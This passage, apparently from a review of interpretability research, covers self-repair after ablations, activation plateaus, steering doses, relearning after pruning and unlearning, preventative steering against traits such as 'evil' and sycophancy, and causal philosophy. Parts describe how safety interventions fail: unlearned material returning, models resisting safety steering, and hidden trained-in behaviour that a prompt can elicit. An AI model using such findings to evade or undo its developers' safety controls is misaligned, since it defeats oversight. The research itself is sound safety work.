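The disturbance can also be in the text from the start. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions, or inserted irrelevant sentences, and gave the altered questions to five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained two small transformers without MLP layers to continue number sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers. The models often still gave the right answer, even though the small ones had never seen a corrupted sequence in training.

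To trace how this happens, the researchers took internal values from a run on the intact text and inserted them into the run on the corrupted text. In the first layer of the ten-layer model, this had about 20 times as much effect at corrupted positions as at intact ones. A few layers later it had more effect at intact positions, and near the last layer it had an effect almost only at the position where the model makes its prediction. The larger models showed a similar shift. Part of this shift would occur in any transformer, since information must reach the last position before it can affect the prediction.

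Garg and Beck treat this recovery as related to self-repair after an ablation but distinct from it. Much of it could come from redundancy in the text. A model that sees 2, 4, 6, a blank, 10 and 12 can work out the next number from the remaining ones, without any part of the model compensating for the blank. When the ten-layer model answered correctly, its internal state at the last position stayed close to its state on the intact text, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in every layer. When it answered incorrectly, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the final layer. In successful runs, then, later layers had no large deviation to correct at that position.

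A simple classifier that read only the larger models' first layer could also partly predict the outcome. It gave a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success about 78% of the time. Some of this predictive power probably reflects how badly the text was corrupted, because the test combined different levels of corruption.

After further training on sequences with half of their numbers corrupted, the ten-layer model's accuracy didn't fall to 50% until corruption reached 90%, up from 40% before the training. Its accuracy on intact sequences hardly changed.

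Garg and Beck also moved the internal state in steps from its value on the intact text towards its value on the corrupted text, and compared the output with a straight-line prediction. A quarter of the way along, the prediction was accurate for both successes and failures. At the end, its error was several times larger for failures than for successes. We would expect this if a model's output hardly responds to small internal changes but shifts abruptly once a change is large enough.

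### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations with the same average and spread as the real ones had no such plateau, so the model seems to tolerate small changes only near activations that real text produces.

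Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, blended the activations for two texts that differed only in their last word. One pair began "He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he" and ended with either "was" or "had". As the blend moved from one text to the other, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. In Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. In untrained OLMo models, the output changed almost linearly with the blend. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

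In GPT-2 Large, the MLP layers produce the plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, found that each successive layer made the flat parts flatter and the jump steeper. When they held the outputs of the MLP layers constant, the plateaus disappeared, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without the normalisation step, so rescaling cannot be the main cause. The general shrinking that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured cannot explain the plateaus on its own either, because if later layers removed a fixed share of every change, the output would respond less steeply but still in a straight line.

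One explanation is error correction. If a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, their directions overlap and each active feature adds a little noise to the others. The model would then benefit from ignoring small, scattered changes while responding to a change in a real feature. Heimersheim and Mendel at first found support for this, because changes towards other real activations left the plateau sooner than random changes did. Heimersheim became less confident of that result after he and a colleague developed a better baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024).

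A stricter test came from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They estimated feature directions from pairs of texts that differed in one respect, such as gender or wealth, and then pushed an early activation along two of these directions at once. Let x and y be the two pushes, each measured as a fraction of the push that would leave the plateau alone. The researchers fitted the edge of the plateau with

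xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, an equal mixture of two directions leaves the plateau at the same total size as a push along one of them, so neither direction is special to the model. A larger p means the mixture needs a larger total size to leave the plateau. The median p was 2.30 for the feature directions and close to 2 for random ones, and the researchers found values above 2 in six models from different families.

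The difference is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a push along a single direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their directions only approximate the model's real features, which would lower p. They also acknowledge that plateaus may exist because training made models robust around the activations that usually occur, not because models correct errors.

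### The dose that reaches the output

Suppose that a steering vector must have a length of 10 to push an activation off its plateau. Raising the length from 4 to 8 will hardly affect the answer, but raising it from 8 to 12 may change it completely. An experimenter who tried only lengths 4 and 8 might conclude that the vector was unrelated to the behaviour.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that steering works this way, with later layers pulling an activation back unless the vector moves it into a different region. This remains a hypothesis, and plateaus are less pronounced when fewer layers follow the intervention. But several studies confirm that the dose poorly predicts the effect. The dose-response curves in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) ruled out an effect proportional to the dose. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*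 (2025), most of the personality traits that the researchers tried to induce grew stronger at low to moderate doses and weaker at high ones, while the answers became steadily less coherent.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard type of steering vector shifts behaviour the wrong way on many inputs, and traces this to directions in which the response curves most sharply. Removing these directions typically shortens the vector by less than 3%, yet steering along them alone reversed the intended behaviour in every condition tested. A vector's length is therefore a poor guide to how much of it helps.

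The effect of a given steering strength also depends on what the model has already written. McKenzie and colleagues found that the same steering derailed the model less after an on-topic passage. Measuring a vector's effect on the first few words may therefore overestimate its effect on the rest of an answer. If an experimenter steers a model during training, the model's weights can also change to offset the vector.

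McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance could protect a model against tampering with its activations, but could also weaken steering that its developers use to make it safer. On their evidence, explicit recovery would make little difference in either case, since it occurred in only 4% of responses from the most resistant model. It may matter even less for the kinds of steering most relevant to safety. The researchers excluded abstract features because models have trouble recognising such steering as abnormal, and they did not test steering towards honesty or harmful content. If off-topic words trigger most restarts, a vector that makes an answer slightly less honest would trigger few, because the answer would stay on topic.

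## How further training offsets edits, removals and added vectors

When a model's weights have changed during training to offset a steering vector, removing the vector exposes the change. A model with a single adjustable number is enough to show how this happens. Let b be that number, a bias, and let s be a fixed shift that the experimenter adds to it, so that the output is b + s. If the training data call for an output of t, half the squared error is

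L = ½(b + s − t)²

The gradient of L with respect to b is b + s − t, which is the error itself. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent subtracts a tenth of the error from b at each step:

new b = b − 0.1(b + s − t)

Suppose that training adjusts a parameter b to bring the output, b + s, to a target t, where s is a constant shift added by the experimenter. Each training step shrinks the error by a tenth, so b approaches t − s. If t is 5, b starts at 5 and the shift is 2, the output first jumps to 7, then returns toward 5 as training lowers b toward 3. This is integral feedback, like the kind that returns a neuron to its usual firing rate.

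| Steps | Bias b | Error with the shift | Error if the shift is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.70 | 0.70 | −1.30 |
| 20 | 3.24 | 0.24 | −1.76 |
| Eventually | 3.00 | 0 | −2.00 |

After 20 steps, about 12% of the shift (0.9²⁰) remains uncorrected. If training continues long enough, the output is right again with the shift in place, and removing the shift then leaves an error of −s.

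We cannot tell from this derivation which of a language model's billions of weights will change to offset a shift. But it does suggest that training responds to an intervention only if the intervention causes errors on the training data.

### Relearning after pruning

Pruning removes a part permanently, usually by setting its weights to zero. This shifts the output by whatever the part contributed. Unlike s, that contribution varies with the text, so a constant bias cannot replace it, but neurons that respond to the same text can. Suppose that the output is a sum in which neuron i has activation aᵢ and output weight wᵢ. With step size η, one training step changes wᵢ by −η × error × aᵢ, which changes the neuron's contribution by

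−η × error × aᵢ²

If one surviving neuron has an activation of 0.9 on place names and another has 0.1, the first neuron's contribution changes 81 times as much. Training should therefore rebuild a lost function mainly from neurons that already respond to similar inputs.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, found signs of this in three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They first fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to label the names of people, places and organisations. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently each neuron responded to place names and other words, pruned the top half, and trained the model again on the same task. As a control, they pruned a random half of DistilGPT2's neurons. The table gives the F1 score for all types of name. F1 combines precision and recall, and is 1 for perfect labelling.

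| Stage | DistilBERT | DistilGPT2 | DistilGPT2, random half pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 passes through the training data | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 8 passes | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability and regained most of it within two passes. The results for DistilGPT2 are harder to interpret. Pruning a random half did more damage than pruning the chosen half, so the ranking cannot have picked out the neurons that mattered most to the task. DistilGPT2 also ended up better than it started, but its original fine-tuning had lasted only three passes, so some of the improvement probably came from the extra training rather than recovery.

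In DistilBERT, the neurons most responsive to place names had been concentrated in the last layer. After retraining, that layer's share of them fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes it also responded to "Damascus" and "Venezuelan", and after eight it responded to a mixture of old and new words. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept because they already represented something similar, as the aᵢ² term would predict, but they warn that the relationship is loose. Their measure also ranks neurons against each other, so some would rank highest even if none had relearned anything. Pruning the newly responsive neurons as well would show whether the recovery depends on them.

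Further training can also restore a function in the parts that originally performed it, rather than shift it to others. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) damaged GPT-2 small's method for the name task by fine-tuning it on sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes, the correct name's average lead had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now copied the repeated name, and L11H10, which normally suppresses the correct name, suppressed the repeated one. Retraining the model on correct sentences returned the heads to their original roles. These heads were still in place and only needed readjustment, whereas the neurons that Lo and colleagues pruned were gone.

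Fine-tuning the undamaged model on correct sentences strengthened the original heads too. It also turned a backup head, L10H10, into an ordinary name mover, whose direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The suppression heads, which work against the right answer, also grew stronger. Fine-tuning may therefore increase the opposition that an ablation can remove, but Chhabra and colleagues did not measure self-repair before and after fine-tuning.

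Training parameters added after the damage can also offset it. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that task-specific language models collapsed after losing about 10% of their neurons, chosen for their importance to the task, and that training with LoRA restored much of their performance. LoRA freezes a model's existing weights and trains small matrices added alongside them.

### Where to edit a fact

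Unlike pruning, which only removes parts of a model, editing changes the model's weights so that it gives a particular new answer. One might expect an edit to work best where the model stores the old answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

The researchers used causal tracing to locate a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then repeat the noisy run, but copy in the outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers from the run without noise, at one token position. The more this raises the probability of "Seattle", the more information about the fact those outputs carry.

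To change a fact, they used several methods, including ROME, which Meng and colleagues had introduced in 2022. ROME edits the last weight matrix of one MLP layer, W, which turns an input vector k into the output Wk. It takes the k that the subject produces and finds an output v that would lead the model to give the new answer. In simplified form, the edited matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

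Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The output for an input at right angles to k doesn't change, and an input that overlaps with k by 10% gets 10% of the change. The full method also uses statistics on other subjects to reduce these side effects.

Hase and colleagues edited 652 facts that GPT-J knew, testing each edit at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored an edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. The average score was 99% at layer 6, ROME's default, and above 96% at every other layer except the last. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well when tracing had found more information there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

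Scores this close to 100% leave little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But the result was similar for weaker editing methods, other measures of success, and edits meant to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Across all these combinations, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and two models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL.

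Compensation probably explains little of this mismatch. The researchers did not train the models after editing them, so only self-repair within a forward pass could have offset an edit. Strong self-repair would have made edits fail, but nearly all succeeded. ROME also chooses v by its effect on the final answer, so v already accounts for any offsetting by later layers.

A simpler explanation is that an edit can override what other layers contribute. Suppose three layers add 1, 3 and 1 to the correct answer's logit. Tracing would single out the second layer, but making any of the three add 8 to a rival's logit puts the rival ahead by at least 3. If later layers offset a quarter of the edit, the rival still gains 6 and wins by at least 1. Hase and colleagues propose something similar, that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. They acknowledge that a transformer's layers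 are not interchangeable in general, which is a difficulty for this idea.

The link between tracing and editing could also be weaker if a model stores several routes to the same fact. Tracing finds where information is sufficient to restore an answer, which may be in more than one place. Hase and colleagues did not separate these causes, so we cannot say how much each contributes. Comparing an edit's direct and total effects could measure the part due to self-repair.

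Further training could still undo a successful edit. By the derivation above, training texts that state the old fact would produce an error and push the weights back. Texts unrelated to the fact would produce no such error, but training on them could still disturb the edit by changing weights that it shares with other knowledge.

### The return of unlearned knowledge

Unlearning methods change a model so that it no longer produces chosen material but keeps its other abilities. Further training can bring the material back. *BLUR* (2025) found that it raised scores on forgotten material for all three methods tested. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), this can happen even if the new training data are harmless and do not contain the forgotten material. In a test on Llama 2, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models recovered forgotten answers more slowly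 after its own method than after several older ones, although retraining a model from the start without the material worked better still.

One reason for the recovery may be that unlearning suppresses an answer without removing the knowledge behind it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning hardly changed a model's activations in the first two-thirds of its layers but changed them sharply in the later ones. For example, if early layers still supply a signal of 3 and unlearning has taught later layers to add −3, the output is 0. Any further training that shrinks the correction to −1 would then bring back a signal of 2.

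*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined how the weights changed during such a recovery. The researchers erased one item from a network and then trained the network on unrelated items. Almost all of the weight movement directly reversed the change that had erased the item, rather than restoring the item through small random changes. The researchers had proposed that this could happen because the network used some of the same features for several items, so training on the others would restore the shared features. In that case, training undid the intervention, and no other part needed to take over.

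In an image generator, by contrast, an erased style returned while the edited weights stayed fixed. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) used six methods to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion, then trained only newly added LoRA parameters on pictures in that style. After 100 training steps, the style was still absent from 72.5% of test images with one method, but from fewer than 20% with each of the other five.

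A model that recovers removed knowledge after further training may have learned it again from that training rather than kept it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this objection to tests that fine-tune a model to see whether the forgotten material comes back. A fairer test compares the model with one that never had the knowledge. If both learn it equally fast, the recovery is not evidence that the first model kept any of it.

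*Lost but not erased* (2026) tested speech models that had learned German, switched to another language and then returned to German. They reached 70% accuracy in 12.8% fewer steps than control models whose first language had been English. The models had kept some trace of German, but they still needed about 87 steps for every 100 the controls needed, so most of the apparent recovery was ordinary learning. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed what the earliest layers had retained.

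How much survives also depends on how long the later training lasts. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar with several levels of rules, then fine-tuned them on data without some of those rules. The missing rules quickly became improbable, but for a while the networks could relearn most of them much faster than networks starting from scratch. This advantage vanished after longer fine-tuning. Rules at the lowest level took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, however long fine-tuning lasted. They were very easy to learn, so undoing the suppression took more time than any surviving knowledge saved.

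### Supplying a trait during training

The same effect can prevent a model from learning a trait. Suppose b starts at 0 and the training data show an unwanted trait, such as flattery, which corresponds to an output of 3. The experimenter adds a shift towards the trait during training and removes the shift afterwards.

| Shift during training | Bias after training, and output without the shift |
|---|---|
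| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 |

With a shift of 3, the output already fits the data, so training doesn't change b, and the model doesn't have the trait once the shift is removed. A larger shift leaves the trait weaker than it was before training.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced this method for language models and called it preventative steering. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when its answers show a trait and when they show the opposite. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that if this vector is added during fine-tuning, training doesn't have to shift the model in that direction to fit the data.

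Teaching a model new facts can make it more inclined to invent others. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B a thousand facts from after its training cutoff and compared two ways of returning its tendency to hallucinate to the original level. The model learned 93% of the facts without steering and 79% when the hallucination vector was added during training. Subtracting the vector after training, while the model wrote its answers, cut the figure to 37%. Subtraction also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while adding the vector during training preserved it.

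They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own answers while adding a persona vector. Matching its own answers requires no change in behaviour, as in the first example above, so the trained model should overcorrect once the vector is removed. As expected, its scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell from above zero to about zero. Its score for "evil" was already near zero, so it had no room to fall.

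### Evidence from the gradient

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested whether training pushes back against the vector. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers full of malicious advice, which raised its score for "evil" to 91.7 out of 100. Adding the "evil" vector at one layer during training, at a strength of 2, limited the score to 33.3. At the start of training, the gradient pushed the activations towards the trait when the vector was absent and away from it when the vector was present. After training with the vector, the model's activations lay further from the trait than before any fine-tuning, as the last row of the table would predict.

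Preventative steering could reduce the trait in models that already had it. When Grant and colleagues continued to train one such model on malicious answers, its trait score ended up 61 points lower with the vector than without it. The effect depended on the vector's direction. Training also counteracted a random vector of the same length, but the model still acquired 98% of the trait.

In the toy model, the shift that minimises the loss also prevents the trait entirely, but this part of the derivation fails in Qwen2.5-7B. There, the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, yet the score for "evil" was still 63.3 at a strength of 1. The score kept falling at strengths that raised the loss, reaching 2.8 at a strength of 9.

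In a further experiment that helps to explain the difference, Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without any vector but deleted the part of the gradient that lay along the trait's direction at every layer. The toy model could not have learned the trait under these conditions, but Qwen learned it almost as strongly as before, scoring 89.6 compared with 90.0. It must have learned the trait through weight changes in other directions. When the researchers instead forced that part of the gradient to point away from the trait, the score was 0.5. Removing the pressure on the weights to learn a trait is therefore not enough to prevent it, and much of the protection from preventative steering seems to come from pushing the weights away from the trait. That push does not explain all of the protection, because deleting this part of the gradient during preventative steering weakened the protection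 but did not eliminate it.

The derivation also predicts that subtracting a vector during training should strengthen a trait. Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventative Steering Has Advantages over Inoculation*, fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on maths problems in Spanish, French and German while subtracting a vector for Spanish. Afterwards the model used much more Spanish. Subtracting a vector for sycophancy likewise made a small Gemma model more sycophantic. But subtracting an "evil" vector from Qwen3-32B while training it on false answers to trivia questions did not make it more harmful. Adding that vector to the finished model also had little effect, so there may have been little for training to offset. A commenter also pointed out that the tests for harmful behaviour used only eight questions.

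If training has offset a vector, adding that vector again could bring the trait back. Inoculation prompting, a related method, carries a similar risk. It requests the unwanted trait in the prompt during training and drops the request afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way rarely showed the trait by default but readily did so when a prompt told them to be evil. Samyani and colleagues found that preventative steering left less of this hidden behaviour than inoculation prompting in most settings, but not all.

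### What preventative steering costs

Preventative steering can block harmless learning along with the unwanted trait. Grant and colleagues wrote all the malicious training answers in capital letters and measured how much the model picked up this habit. Without the vector, 99.4% of the model's letters were capitals, compared with 50.8% at a strength of 2. Strengths of 3 or more prevented nearly all of the malice but also blocked the capitals. In Chen and Arditi's experiment, steering interfered with learning new facts.

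The method sometimes has little effect. When Grant and colleagues used it on data full of invented claims, Qwen2.5-7B's hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. Chen and Arditi may have succeeded because their data was milder, consisting of true facts, or because they steered every layer instead of one.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also steered one layer and examined how this affected refusals of harmful requests. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Steering against hallucination left that trait at 70% or more in all three models but made them refuse far more often. On one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama and from 91.2% to 6.3% in the larger Qwen model. Tang and colleagues suspect that training on invented claims had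 weakened the models' refusals, and that the vector largely counteracted this.

Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, the success rate on the same test rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while results on a different safety test improved slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance. MMLU scores and the coherence of the answers changed little throughout, so a developer who checked only those would have missed even the large shifts in refusal.

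## Why a small ablation effect does not show that a part is unimportant

When an ablation barely changes a network's output, researchers often conclude that the ablated part did little. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The experimenter removed the part.
2. Nothing else relevant changed.
3. The output barely moved.
4. Therefore, the part did little in the intact network.

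Removing an important part can have only a small effect if other parts compensate. When Gong and colleagues removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, the backup heads' contribution nearly tripled. The correct name's lead fell only slightly because this gain offset most of the large loss from removing the name movers.

Better technique can prevent a leaking drug or an unnatural replacement vector, but it does not make that premise true, because the rest of the network can still respond. In *Mechanistic Explanation*, the philosopher James Woodward (2013) describes an intervention on X as a manipulation that affects Y only through the change in X, and he counts precisely targeted ablations in neurobiology as examples. An ablation can meet this standard and still trigger compensation, because the backup's response is an effect of the change in X.

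The argument can also fail when all three premises are true. If both inputs to an OR gate are active, removing one changes neither the other input nor the output, even though the removed input was enough to produce the output by itself. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that a part's contribution equals the difference its removal makes. Without that premise, the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that the network can produce this output when the part is removed.

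### Large effects can mislead too

Experimenters can also overestimate a part's importance. Silencing the songbird area Nif ruined the song within minutes, but birds sang almost normally two days after losing Nif altogether. The sudden loss of input from Nif had disrupted another area, HVC. An experimenter who overlooked this would credit Nif with work that HVC does.

Suppose a later component in an artificial network multiplies a signal x by the output s of a supporting part, and s is 1 on every text. Zero-ablating the supporting part removes the whole signal, even though x comes from elsewhere. Mean ablation leaves s at 1 and changes nothing. The network depends on the part being active, but its output carries no information about the text.

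*Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* examines a similar contrast in embryonic development, where a protein may only permit a process whose instructions are already in the cells. Woodward had proposed distinguishing instructive from permissive causes by their specificity, roughly how finely changes in the cause control changes in the effect. The paper argues that comparing the specificity of two causes is not enough. The product of x and s illustrates the problem, because an experimenter could control the output as finely by varying s as by varying x. The two differ in that only x varies from text to text in normal use.

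### Overdetermination and pre-emption

The assumption that a part's contribution equals what is lost when it is removed comes from the counterfactual theory of causation. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. Lawyers apply the same idea in the "but-for" test.

Philosophers have long discussed cases where this test fails. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If the rocks strike together and either would have been enough, the shattering is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood, her throw pre-empts his. In both cases the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so by this test her throw was not a cause.

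The OR gate with two active inputs is a case of overdetermination, and a backup that works only when the primary fails is a case of pre-emption. McGrath and colleagues ask whether an output should be attributed to the layer that acts in the intact model or to the circuits that compensate after an ablation. They suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event, might help answer this.

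*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows some variables to be frozen at their actual values during the but-for test. An event is a cause of an outcome if both happened, changing the event would have prevented the outcome with some set of other variables frozen, and the event includes nothing superfluous.

In the pre-emption case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. No fact we could hold fixed in this way makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

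The same reasoning applies to a backup that never acted. In the rewired OR gate described earlier, the backup B follows the rule B = 1 − P, where P is the primary. If we freeze B at its actual value of 0 and remove the primary, the output falls to 0. The primary therefore caused the output, and the backup did not, even though it could have produced the output by itself.

Freezing does not reveal either input's effect in the overdetermined OR gate, because holding one input at 1 keeps the output at 1 whatever the other input is. Under Halpern's modified definition, the two inputs together are the cause and each is part of it, but under his two earlier definitions, each input is a cause by itself.

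Measuring a direct effect means freezing every other component, whereas Halpern's definition allows us to freeze only the backup. The difference matters for early components because they act mainly through later ones, so freezing only the backup can reveal influence that freezing every other component would hide.

Whether the definition counts a throw as a cause depends on which variables the causal model includes. If the model includes only the two throws and the bottle, the definition gives the same verdict for Suzy and Billy. Similarly, an experimenter who records only which attention heads were present and whether the answer was right cannot distinguish a pre-empted backup from a redundant copy. Halpern does not claim to have proved his definition correct, and says the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

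Actual causation is normally all or nothing, but Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses a graded measure of responsibility that he developed with Hana Chockler. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before any one supporter's vote becomes decisive, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. By the same rule, each active input to the OR gate has a responsibility of 1/2.

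### Why regulated systems hide their causes

Scientists who try to infer causes from data commonly assume *faithfulness*, which roughly means that causally connected variables will also be statistically dependent. The assumption fails if two causal paths cancel. Suppose that X affects Y directly with strength α, and also affects M, which in turn affects Y:

M = βX

Y = αX + γM = (α + βγ)X

If α = −βγ, Y doesn't vary with X at all. For example, exercise might burn 300 calories and make someone hungry enough to eat 300 more. Full erasure in McGrath and colleagues' toy equation has the same structure, with α = 1, β = −1 and γ = 1. Intervening on X doesn't reveal its connection to Y either if M can still change in response.

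Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, argues that balanced mechanisms should be common in biology because organisms that keep their internal conditions stable are more likely to survive. This answers the usual defence of faithfulness, which is that exact cancellation has a probability of zero if the strengths take random values. Natural selection is not a random draw of mechanisms. Andersen compares this to our use of rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the number line is almost certain to be irrational, yet we use rational numbers constantly because we don't get our numbers by drawing them at random.

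Her main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water changes with the tides. The slugs can seal themselves off from the water, and two kinds of ion pump together keep the balance of sodium and potassium in their muscle cells stable. Across the range of conditions they normally meet, external and internal salinity are statistically independent, although one affects the other in several ways. Someone with only the measurements might conclude that the water's salinity does not matter to the slug.

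Andersen adds that an inexact balance can also hide a dependence, because the remaining dependence may be smaller than the measurement error, or the system may recover too fast for the instrument. If a process recovers in 50 milliseconds and the experimenter samples it every 500 milliseconds, the disturbance may never appear in the data. *When Dependence Disappears* makes a similar point about finite samples, in which a very weak dependence can look like none.

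Training does not choose a language model's weights at random, so the argument that exact cancellation has zero probability is no more reassuring for language models. In Pythia-1.4B, repair almost exactly cancelled the effect of removing name-copying heads, although it offset less than half of that effect in the larger Pythia models.

Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, argues that homeostasis violates faithfulness in a different way from cancelling paths. His example is the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outwards and reduce the flow of steam, which slows the engine. A brief change in the engine's load affects its speed at first but has little effect later, after the governor has corrected it.

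Weinberger considers this harmless as long as the causal model fits the timescale. The brief change in load is not a cause of the engine's long-run speed, so a long-run model can leave it out. By the same reasoning, an animal's normal performance a week after a lesion is good evidence that the animal can eventually do without the lost area. This evidence misleads only when someone uses it to infer what the area did before the lesion.

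A single forward pass has no feedback loop, so the relevant problem is cancellation. Language model researchers also have an advantage over biologists, because they know a transformer's connections and can hold M fixed. Andersen points out that choosing an intervention to expose hidden balance generally requires knowing the causal structure, which is often what the biologist is trying to discover.

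### Can an experimenter alter one part independently?

A related dispute concerns *modularity*, the idea that an experimenter can change one causal relationship in a system without changing the others. Woodward defines a system of equations as modular if each equation remains valid over some range of changes to its inputs, and if an experimenter can set the variable that any one equation determines without disrupting the other equations.

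Boone's *Robustness and Modularity* illustrates this with a mousetrap. The positions of the catch and the holding bar normally determine how far back the hammer sits. If someone pulls the hammer back by hand, they no longer determine this, but the spring still drives the hammer by the same rule.

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell argues that many biological systems are not modular. Deleting a gene often produces no visible change in an organism, which she attributes to the remaining causal relationships reorganising. If she is right, intervening on one gene changes the structure the experimenter hoped to discover. Mitchell concludes that researchers need other methods of causal inference for such systems.

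Boone replies that this kind of robustness often comes from feedback control. A feedback loop can restore a function while every relationship within the loop stays the same. Loops make causal inference harder, but Boone argues that experimenters need modularity to study them, because without it they could not trace a change back to the part they altered.

When a language model self-repairs after an ablation, the outputs of other components change, but the rules that produce those outputs do not. In the example above, removing the primary changes the backup's output from 0 to 1, but the rule B = 1 − P stays the same. Likewise, every remaining component in a transformer computes the same function after an ablation as before, because its weights are fixed. Self-repair therefore does not violate modularity.

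Further training changes the weights, and therefore the functions that components compute. Whether this violates modularity depends on whether we treat the weights as constants or as variables. Training disrupts equations that contain the weights as constants, but if the weights are variables, the rule by which errors change them stays the same throughout. We can describe synaptic scaling in either way too. Mitchell's argument is stronger against models that leave out these slow changes, and Boone's reply is stronger for models that include them.

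Biologists may not know which slow changes to include. Woodward says that a case where disrupting one gene activates another needs a more complex treatment. He also agrees that many biological systems behave less like machines than mechanistic explanations suggest.

### Missed causes in language models

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that researchers who interpret language models rely on the counterfactual theory of causation without adequately accounting for its known problems. He classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption. He also describes how overdetermination could arise when a component's response levels off. For example, if either of two neurons alone raises a third neuron's activation to 9.5, and both together raise it to 10, then removing one lowers it by only 0.5. An experimenter who tests them one at a time may therefore dismiss both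 as unimportant.

When he wrote, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in large language models of simultaneous overdetermination, where several components are each enough to produce the same output. He notes that the effects of several components usually add up, so each one's contribution can be measured.

In a case of pre-emption, ablating one component at a time can miss both the primary cause and its backup. Mueller's description implies this, since a complete backup preserves the output when the primary cause is removed, yet he writes that simple ablations would find the primary cause and miss only the backup. His claim holds if the backup compensates only partially, or if the experimenter measures something other than the total effect. Wang and colleagues, for instance, identified GPT-2 small's name movers by their direct effect on the logits.

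A part can also have a small effect on the output because the last event in a causal chain does not always depend on the first. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder.

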